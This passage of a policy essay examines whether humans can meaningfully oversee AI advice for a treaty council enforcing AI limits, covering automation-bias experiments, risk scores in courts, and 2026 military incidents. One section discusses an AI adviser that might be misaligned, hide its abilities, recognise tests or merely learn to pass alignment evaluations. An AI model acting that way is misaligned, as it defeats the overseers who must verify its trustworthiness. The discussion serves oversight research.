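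Two very different AI systems can still make the same mistake if they use the same evidence. If the owner of a data centre tampers with its power meter, every adviser that relies on the meter may be wrong. The advisers therefore need independent sources of evidence as well as different designs.

People can provide some of the evidence needed to check the AI's advice. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty provides for interviews with researchers and tips from whistleblowers. These can serve as a check only if the council can get them without the AI summarising them or deciding which ones deserve attention. Human analysts would also need to write down their conclusions before reading the AI's.

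An analyst can be less accurate than an AI system and still provide a better second opinion. Suppose the main adviser errs 10 percent of the time and a human analyst errs 20 percent of the time, but their errors correlate at only 0.2, about the level among human forecasters. Both will be wrong in 4.4 percent of cases. If the second opinion came instead from an AI system that also errs 10 percent of the time, but whose errors correlate with the main adviser's at 0.5, both would be wrong in 5.5 percent of cases. Nobody has measured this correlation for treaty analysts, and it would probably rise if they consulted the same AI every day. The analyst would also disagree with the main adviser more often than the second AI would, in about one case in five, and the council would need time to resolve each disagreement.

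Human sources can be biased, since whistleblowers may have grudges and intelligence services may want a rival's data centre closed. Inspectors who visit the site can settle some disputes over these sources' claims by counting chips, taking their own power readings and talking to staff. Inspection is therefore the strongest check on claims about what exists now, and the one that depends least on anyone's judgement.

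However, visiting the sites that the AI flags will not expose the sites it has left out. To find those, the council could also inspect sites at random from a list that people have compiled without the AI, perhaps from electricity companies' customer records. If there are 1,000 large sites and the AI has not reported known violations at five of them, 100 random inspections have about a 41 percent chance of reaching at least one of the five. A fresh sample each year would raise the chance to about 79 percent after three years. This assumes that the list is complete and that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one, though a determined violator would try to hide it. Inspections under the draft also need the Executive Council's consensus, so its members would have to approve a quota of random visits before anyone knew whose sites would come up.

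### Whether the adviser itself is trustworthy

The council would also have to judge whether its adviser is misaligned, which nobody can settle by inspecting a building. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a leading developer currently argues the point. It concludes that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and alignment test results. It also acknowledges that the models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may realise more often that they are being tested, than Anthropic believes. The report includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

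METR reviewed the argument in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

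Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although Anthropic made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. A treaty council would want more access, but access alone would not be enough because researchers don't yet agree on what to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has an established way to test whether more capable AI would work against the people in charge of it. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

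METR's reason for thinking the risk low would also weaken as AI improved. Under the draft treaty, AI's limited ability could still provide some reassurance while the treaty's ban held. But Plan A's governments would need evidence that the AI had good intentions, which no developer can yet supply.

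## How often officials overrule machine advice

Officials who can check an AI adviser's report may still accept it without looking. They may also reject a sound report because they distrust machines, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In its summary of the research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the system didn't flag.

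A council that trusts its adviser too much could seize an innocent company's chips, or never visit a hidden site because no alarm went off. It could also dismiss a true warning until the forbidden training run is over, if it trusts the adviser too little. Rejecting a machine's correct assessment can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

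### Experiments with wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) provides the baseline for security decisions. In 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants saw a partly hidden plane for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

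People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more likely to defer to it. A changed answer can be an improvement, so these figures show how much the advice influenced people but not how much harm it did.

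Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the plane against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent. The researchers tentatively attribute the difference to military education. However, the cadets were identifying pictures for a little course credit, which is very different from deciding on a strike.

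The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than bias. But the 516 cadet trials behind that figure are about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it appears to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

Even doctors trained to evaluate AI output did worse when a language model's suggestions contained errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. They were free to ignore ChatGPT's suggestions, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent consulted them. For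 half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the others. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

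*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a much lower figure for pathology experts, who abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so the rate must have been higher when the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Some of the older evidence probably exaggerates automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine had used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers a similar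 hint from real clinics. It compared doctors' notes written with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments.

### Courts and agencies that use risk scores

Judges and civil servants have used risk scores for years, and how often they overrule the scores varies widely. In Catalonia, prison staff use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the staff's final assessment matches the program's in at least 95 percent of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). Spanish police who assess the danger to victims of domestic violence may raise the automatic score if they think it is too low. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic score in 95 percent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch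 (*In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*).

American judges overrule machine advice far more often. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large city where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges overruled it in 18 percent of cases, rejecting 12 percent of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain. A treaty council might show a similar imbalance, overruling advice to strike far more readily than advice to wait. That would protect innocent owners but also help a violator who needed only a few more weeks.

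In the first randomised field trial of risk scores, judges who received the recommendations followed them about 70 percent of the time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this trial and other court studies and finds no sign that judges rely too much on scores. In Virginia, judges used the scores less over time and were lenient with young defendants whose scores were high.

Advice can still change decisions even when it misleads no one. The economist Alex Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation meant judges would take less of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. A minister who bombed the wrong building on an AI system's advice, or ignored a real violation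 because the system rated it unlikely, would have the same excuse.

Evidence from American courts doesn't show that officials will stand up to a very capable adviser. Most court scores come from simple formulas with a few inputs, such as age and criminal record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six such pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges have good reason to disagree with a tool like that. Officials would get much less practice in disagreeing with an AI adviser that was nearly always right. Kahn and her co-authors also quote a research review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones.

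### Do people improve on the machine?

Angelova and her co-authors compared each judge who overruled the bail algorithm with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly seven in ten would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule. The judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court appearances or new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

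The remaining tenth of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as the other judges did, but they made better use of facts it lacked, and said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by recent events. After a case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. A council that had just missed a violation might similarly become more likely to act against an innocent data centre.

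*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which risk scores didn't make a judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. How much a human adds therefore depends on the person, the machine and the question being decided.

In medicine, language models working alone have tended to outscore doctors, including those who use them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with access scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. A later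 trial with 70 clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate*, used a system that pointed out where the clinician's diagnosis differed from the AI's. This raised accuracy from 75 percent to between 82 and 85. The AI alone scored 90, but its lead over clinicians using the system was not statistically significant.

If these results carried over to treaty enforcement, a council that wanted the highest average accuracy would very rarely overrule its adviser. But the case for human control doesn't rest on average accuracy, and none of the AIs in these trials was trying to deceive its user. An official who stops one air strike engineered by a misaligned adviser is worth having, even if they also wrongly reject several good recommendations to inspect a site. The trials give little reason, though, to expect the official to recognize the air strike as the recommendation to reject.

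Evidence is mixed on whether people resist the recommendations they should resist. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of child welfare workers who screened calls with the help of a risk score. They were less likely to follow the score when the computer had displayed an incorrect one, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. In another study the paper cites, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

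### Deference or good advice?

The override rate that Boudreaux would track cannot by itself tell deference from good advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) separates the two by asking what an official would have decided without any advice. Deference is then the chance that the official follows the advice when it differs from that default. If *a* is the share of cases where the two would have matched anyway, and *d* is the rate of deference in the rest, the observed rate of agreement is

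*a* + (1 − *a*)*d*

A 95 percent agreement rate doesn't show how often officials defer to the adviser. They could reach that rate by independently coming to the same conclusion in 95 percent of cases and never giving way in the rest, or by independently matching it in only half of cases and giving way in nine out of ten disagreements. In the Catalan prisons, the staff also interview the inmates and enter the answers from which the program calculates its result, so some of the 95 percent reflects the staff agreeing with their own earlier judgments.

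Records of how often officials overrule machine advice cannot show who was right. *Triage Score* (2026), which analyses a trial with 9,855 bail cases, points out that a table comparing judges' decisions with the recommendations cannot show how often the judges decide correctly, because no one knows what would have happened under a different decision.

To measure deference, the council has to learn what its officials would have decided without the machine's advice. It could have them write down a decision before they see the advice, then count how often they change it. It could also withhold the advice in a random selection of minor cases, as the bail trials did, and see whether decisions differ. Either method would work for routine inspections, but neither is safe to use on a suspected secret superintelligence project.

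Lee and colleagues used a subtler method at a selective American university. They built two equally accurate models for scoring applicants, but the models put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random, for each of 19,545 applications. Neither model was known to be worse, so the researchers did not knowingly treat any applicant badly. A more favourable score barely changed an applicant's chances, so the officers were not deferring to it, though the experiment couldn't rule out that they were hardly using it. A council with two comparable monitoring systems could run the same test on its analysts, and a large effect would be a clear warning that they were deferring to the system.

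### When the law treats advice as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. An agency might try to avoid this rule by having an official approve every result, and European judges have already had to decide when human approval is meaningless. The law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that the article "has a big hole" for cases like the Catalan prisons, where nobody has to follow the program's output.

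In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a gap in the rules on automated decisions. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have been accountable for the result. By that standard, an AI system that recommends sanctions could be making the decision even if a council votes on it.

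The Court didn't say what rate of agreement with a score counts as drawing strongly on it, and the formula above shows why no single rate could settle the question. The ruling protects only individuals, so a company that owned a suspect data centre couldn't rely on it. The GDPR also doesn't cover national security. A treaty would therefore need its own rule.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency and can disregard or reverse the output. For systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed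 delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and the courts. The Act exempts purely military and national security systems, so much of what a treaty council would do falls outside it.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Awareness alone looks like a weak remedy, judging by the trained doctors in Pakistan. Asking people to decide before they see the advice is more promising, as *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. It did not clearly improve results in *From Tool to Teammate*, where clinicians who gave their own diagnosis first scored 82 percent and those who saw the AI's first scored 85, a difference that could be chance. People in the aircraft experiments also answered first, and some still abandoned correct answers. The better reason for a council to adopt the practice may be that it records how often members change their minds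 to follow the advice.

Explanations of an AI's advice reduce over-reliance if checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can increase it otherwise. An explanation that specifies which room to search could help inspectors a great deal. A fluent account of why a foreign government will not retaliate might only make the council more confident.

Telling people how far to trust a system works for some of them. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when researchers described the system as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to civilians of the same age. A council's staff would presumably behave more like the cadets, but they could respond to a warning only if someone had included one.

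The effort needed to disagree also affects how often people overrule a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Many agencies add such effort by requiring written reasons from officials who depart from the advice but not from those who accept it. A council could ask for reasons in both cases.

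Another remedy is to use worse AI. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's experiment with professional recruiters, found that those who worked with a lower-quality system learned to interact with it better and improved their performance. The effect came from the more experienced recruiters. No council would choose a bad adviser for judging air strikes, but it could get some of the benefit by planting errors in exercises, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. The size of that benefit is unknown, because the doctors' trial planted errors to measure deference, not to reduce it. The exercises would also have to be frequent, because officials who caught all 20 errors planted in a year could still be missing up to 14 percent of such errors, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

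More time to deliberate may help less than expected. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave up correct judgements about 7 percent of the time whether or not they were under time pressure, but their estimates were less accurate when they were hurried.

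## Military decisions made on AI analysis in 2026

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American officers decided thousands of times whether to use military force, and AI did much of the analysis they relied on. In one case they cancelled an operation against a Chinese ship after military aircraft had taken off. In another, missiles hit a school that a military database still listed as a military site.

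### The report about the Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the first case for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, an intelligence report had circulated in the American military, warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

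Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the warning came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. The analyst had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined it with public information and signals intelligence from classified databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

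Commanders accepted the report without questioning it. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and cancelled the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

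This account rests on four anonymous sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that two of them described the boarding party and the other two described the aircraft. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP, the news agency whose story The Straits Times ran as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The other outlets retold CNN's story, so they don't corroborate it. The claim that the report "almost started a war" was one source's opinion, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest.

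If the story is accurate, officers nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of something the chatbot made up, even though it only advised them. The incident would be the closest thing yet to a trial of the arrangement a treaty council would use. The council could face the same decision about a ship suspected of carrying undeclared AI chips.

### What caught the mistake

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN's report doesn't explain how anyone discovered the error. Someone may have happened to have doubts, or a rule may have required officers to trace the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, in which case a designed safeguard worked, though very late.

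The available evidence slightly favours luck as the reason the error was caught. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, and that the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes. Different organisations use different systems and safety procedures (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Officials also seem to have learned only during the second look that AI had helped to write the report, which a check designed for AI output would have established first. But commanders often review their intelligence again before a risky operation, so the second look may have been routine.

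One success doesn't show how reliable such a check is. If a last-minute review caught nine out of ten false reports, a military that prepared ten operations a year on false reports would still have about a 65 percent chance of carrying out at least one in a given year. The number of false reports could easily grow, since the Pentagon plans, under its January 2026 AI strategy, to give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff.

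The analyst's second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers would probably have questioned the chatbot's original answer, but Schuler notes that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence report. That format is normally a sign that a trained person has weighed the sources, but AI can now reproduce it when nobody has.

The officials had some advantages that a treaty council might lack. They could still read the underlying intelligence, and they could postpone the boarding without losing the ship, because it was moving slowly. Boarding would also have exposed the mistake, although it would have caused a confrontation with China. A council that bombed a data centre on a false report would discover its mistake only by examining the wreckage, if at all.

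The best-known agreement on human control of weapons would not have applied here. In 2024 the United States and China stated that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but they did not address what AI may tell the people who do. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in and around nuclear command systems could give leaders false confidence in their information, and recommends that governments examine conventional sensors and intelligence systems too. A chatbot used by an analyst in a special operations command is a good example of why they should look beyond nuclear systems.

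### The Maven system and the school in Minab

American forces planned most of their strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Maven also contains Anthropic's Claude. In an NPR interview reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, the interviewee said that Claude can help plan courses of action, match weapons to targets and assist with every step towards approving a target except the approval itself.

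O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war. One was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds.

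Reported death tolls vary. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* summarises an early report of 175 to 180 dead. Erfan cites totals from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children, and O'Connor's November article gives 156, including 120 children. The figures for children nearly agree, especially if 120 is rounded, so most of the uncertainty seems to be about how many adults died. The latest total, 156, is the best one to use until an official count appears.

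The best-documented cause is old data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that in 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site, which the United States had classified as a naval facility. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool, but nobody had connected the tool to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and the imagery they used was seven years old. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, although government auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

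Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people approved the strike, but witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether it vetted them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

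AI's part in the mistake is much less certain. According to Erfan's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, Pentagon investigators named overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. That finding is weaker than Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, 2026).

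The United States had not formally accepted responsibility by late September, although Cooper had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. A human planner who relied on the same database would have seen the same wrong label, so the old data could explain the strike without any fault in the AI. The findings might show whether AI had replaced a human check that would have found the school.

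### One target every 86 seconds

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, but that rate doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target. Planners can choose targets for the first day of a war well in advance, and different teams can review different targets at once. If 50 teams had divided the 1,000 targets equally and done all their work that day, each team would have had 72 minutes per target. With 30 eight-hour days to prepare, each would have had 12 hours per target. The 86-second limit would have applied only to a single official who had to approve every target that day without sleeping.

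Nobody has published the review times. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small", but gave no figure. In Minab's case, another hour with the same database might not have helped, because several earlier reviews had failed to correct the entry. A recent satellite picture might have saved the school, even if reviewers had only ten minutes to study it.

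The pace more clearly affects the number of mistakes. If one target in a thousand is a misidentified civilian building, an opening day of 1,000 strikes will hit one on average, and the roughly 13,000 targets struck in the first month will include about 13. A military that strikes ten times as many targets has to cut its error rate by 90% to keep the number of mistakes constant. Feldstein also thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. According to O'Connor, Cooper had reportedly told the White House by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued.

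### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza led to an earlier dispute about human approval. Keating cites a report in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system meant to identify members of Hamas. The magazine also reported evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. The soldiers' approvals appear to be the hurried ones that *Signals in the Noise* cites.

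The Israeli army disputed this when the magazine published its report in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, and described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently. Like the story of the Chinese ship, the magazine's account relied on anonymous sources, and outsiders can't check it against the army's records.

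If the magazine is right, a thousand approvals could have included about a hundred people wrongly identified as militants, and the officers' review would have removed very few of them. Lavender's reviewers would then have failed mainly because they had too little time, whereas those who handled the Minab target lacked accurate information. Giving each official another hour could fix the first problem but not the second. The army's rule on independent examination would have been a sensible safeguard if officers followed it, but whether they did is disputed.

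### Human intelligence fails without AI

People made equally serious mistakes long before chatbots. The Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and O'Connor notes that investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew.

The case of the Chinese ship also has a close precedent. In 1993, American intelligence agencies concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was held up at sea for weeks before Saudi inspectors, with American advisers, searched it in the port of Dammam and found no such chemicals. The error at Minab resembles one from 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a military procurement office, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

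Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this kind of error if it only copied existing military tasks.

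These precedents suggest that human intelligence work was already unsafe before AI arrived. They don't show that AI is harmless, because a military could make fewer mistakes per target and still kill more civilians by striking many more targets. A fair comparison would need error rates for similar strikes with and without AI, and no military has published them. The best attempt so far is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early American experiments with AI in Somalia. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose when AI was introduced and saw no evidence that AI had reduced it. The rise could have had other causes, such as a change in the number or type of strikes.

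The Yinhe case is encouraging in one respect. Officials settled a dangerous accusation by opening the containers, with China's agreement and a few weeks' delay. A treaty council's inspectors could check a suspected chip shipment the same way.

### Changes to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system after the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing old targets before a strike.

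These changes address the failure at Minab quite directly, since public information might reveal a school that a military database has missed. But Maven still can't correct the official database by itself. If it flags a mistake and nobody changes the entry, the same wrong label could reappear in the next plan. Letting Maven make the correction automatically would be risky, because an AI system that could quietly reclassify a building as military would gain influence over who gets bombed. It is safer to make a named person responsible for resolving each flag by a deadline.

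The upgrades also make commanders more dependent on AI, which now helps to check targets as well as find them. Pentagon officials stress that Maven neither selects nor removes targets on its own and that commanders decide on strikes. But an analyst who gets used to Maven's warnings might assume that a target without one is safe to strike. Experiments on automation bias give reason to expect this kind of omission.

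### Designing advice that people can challenge

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes four requirements for keeping people in control of military systems. Authorised staff must be able to reject the AI's output without disrupting their work, and to trace the model, data and rules that produced it. Uncertain or high-stakes cases must go automatically to more senior reviewers, and the AI's output must never directly trigger the use of force.

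Both American cases apparently met the last requirement, and it wasn't enough. Traceability would have helped most with the Chinese ship, because commanders would have received the report with a label identifying the chatbot's conclusion and its sources. Automatic escalation could have brought in senior reviewers before any aircraft took off, since an accusation that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components is obviously high-stakes. At Minab, an analyst in effect challenged the official classification in 2019, but the challenge went into a separate database, and the system had no way to deliver it to the people choosing targets.

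The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu have not tested it. Labels could also lose their effect. If nearly every intelligence report carries a note that AI helped to write it, officers may rarely notice the note.

Wei and Shu are mainly concerned about the companies that supply the AI. They discuss a 2026 dispute in which the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after disagreements over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A supplier can change a model, restrict its use or withdraw it, and so affect military decisions without giving orders. They propose that the state keep its own logs and approval rules, control when models change, and have a replacement ready. A treaty council would need these safeguards even more than a national army, because its AI adviser might come from a company in one of the countries it was monitoring.

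Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that a last-minute human override is the least reliable safeguard in war. He gives the example of a vague warning about a white van. A tired soldier under pressure has no better information than the system, he says, and designers can build any consistent clues the soldier relies on into the model. He wants people to decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, then monitor the system for signs of failure. He would hold designers, buyers and commanders each accountable for their part in any mistake.

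The cancelled boarding is a partial counterexample, because a late check by officials apparently prevented a serious mistake. But unlike Santoro's soldier, those officials could examine the underlying intelligence. Santoro's advice would suit a council's routine monitoring, where the council could set thresholds for inspections and track false alarms. It would work less well for military strikes on data centres, which would be too rare to form a pattern. Even in Iran, where there were a thousand targets, someone watching for unusual trends would probably have missed one mislabelled building.

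Some decisions also can't be reduced to thresholds. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes how, under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser assesses whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser separately assesses whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still split an alliance or anger a country whose help is needed for peace. Summers wants governments to agree on which judgements must remain human before they fully integrate these systems. Even if the Chinese ship had been carrying nuclear components, somebody would have had to decide whether seizing them was worth a confrontation with China.

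Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results after an operation, because the military then can't tell whether its tools are helping. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. A treaty could include such a rule, which would give officials a strong incentive to check their targets first. However, the council would have to keep monitoring by other means during the pause, since a covert project could use several months without enforcement to finish its training run.

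## How fast human enforcers would need to act

A covert project gains from a break in enforcement only if it can finish before enforcement resumes. More generally, human enforcers can stop a violation if

detection time + verification time + decision time + action time < breakout time

The left side is the response time, measured from the start of the violation until enforcers have acted. Breakout time is measured from the start of the violation until the violator reaches a result that enforcers can no longer undo.

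Suppose the owner of the suspect data centre begins a forbidden training run that needs 60 days. The council's AI adviser notices the unusual power use after 20 days. Getting inspectors into the building takes a day, and hearing the owner's explanation takes another five. The council then debates for ten days, and seizing the chips takes two. The run stops on day 38, 22 days before it would have finished. If better training methods later cut such a run to 20 days, a council working at the same speed would seize the chips 18 days after the run had finished.

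Nobody knows exactly beforehand how long a council will take to respond or how long a violator will take to break out, so the council has to compare its slowest plausible response with the violator's fastest plausible breakout. A punishment that comes too late to stop one violator may still discourage the next, but that helps little if the first has gained a superintelligence and become too powerful to punish.

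### What takes up the time

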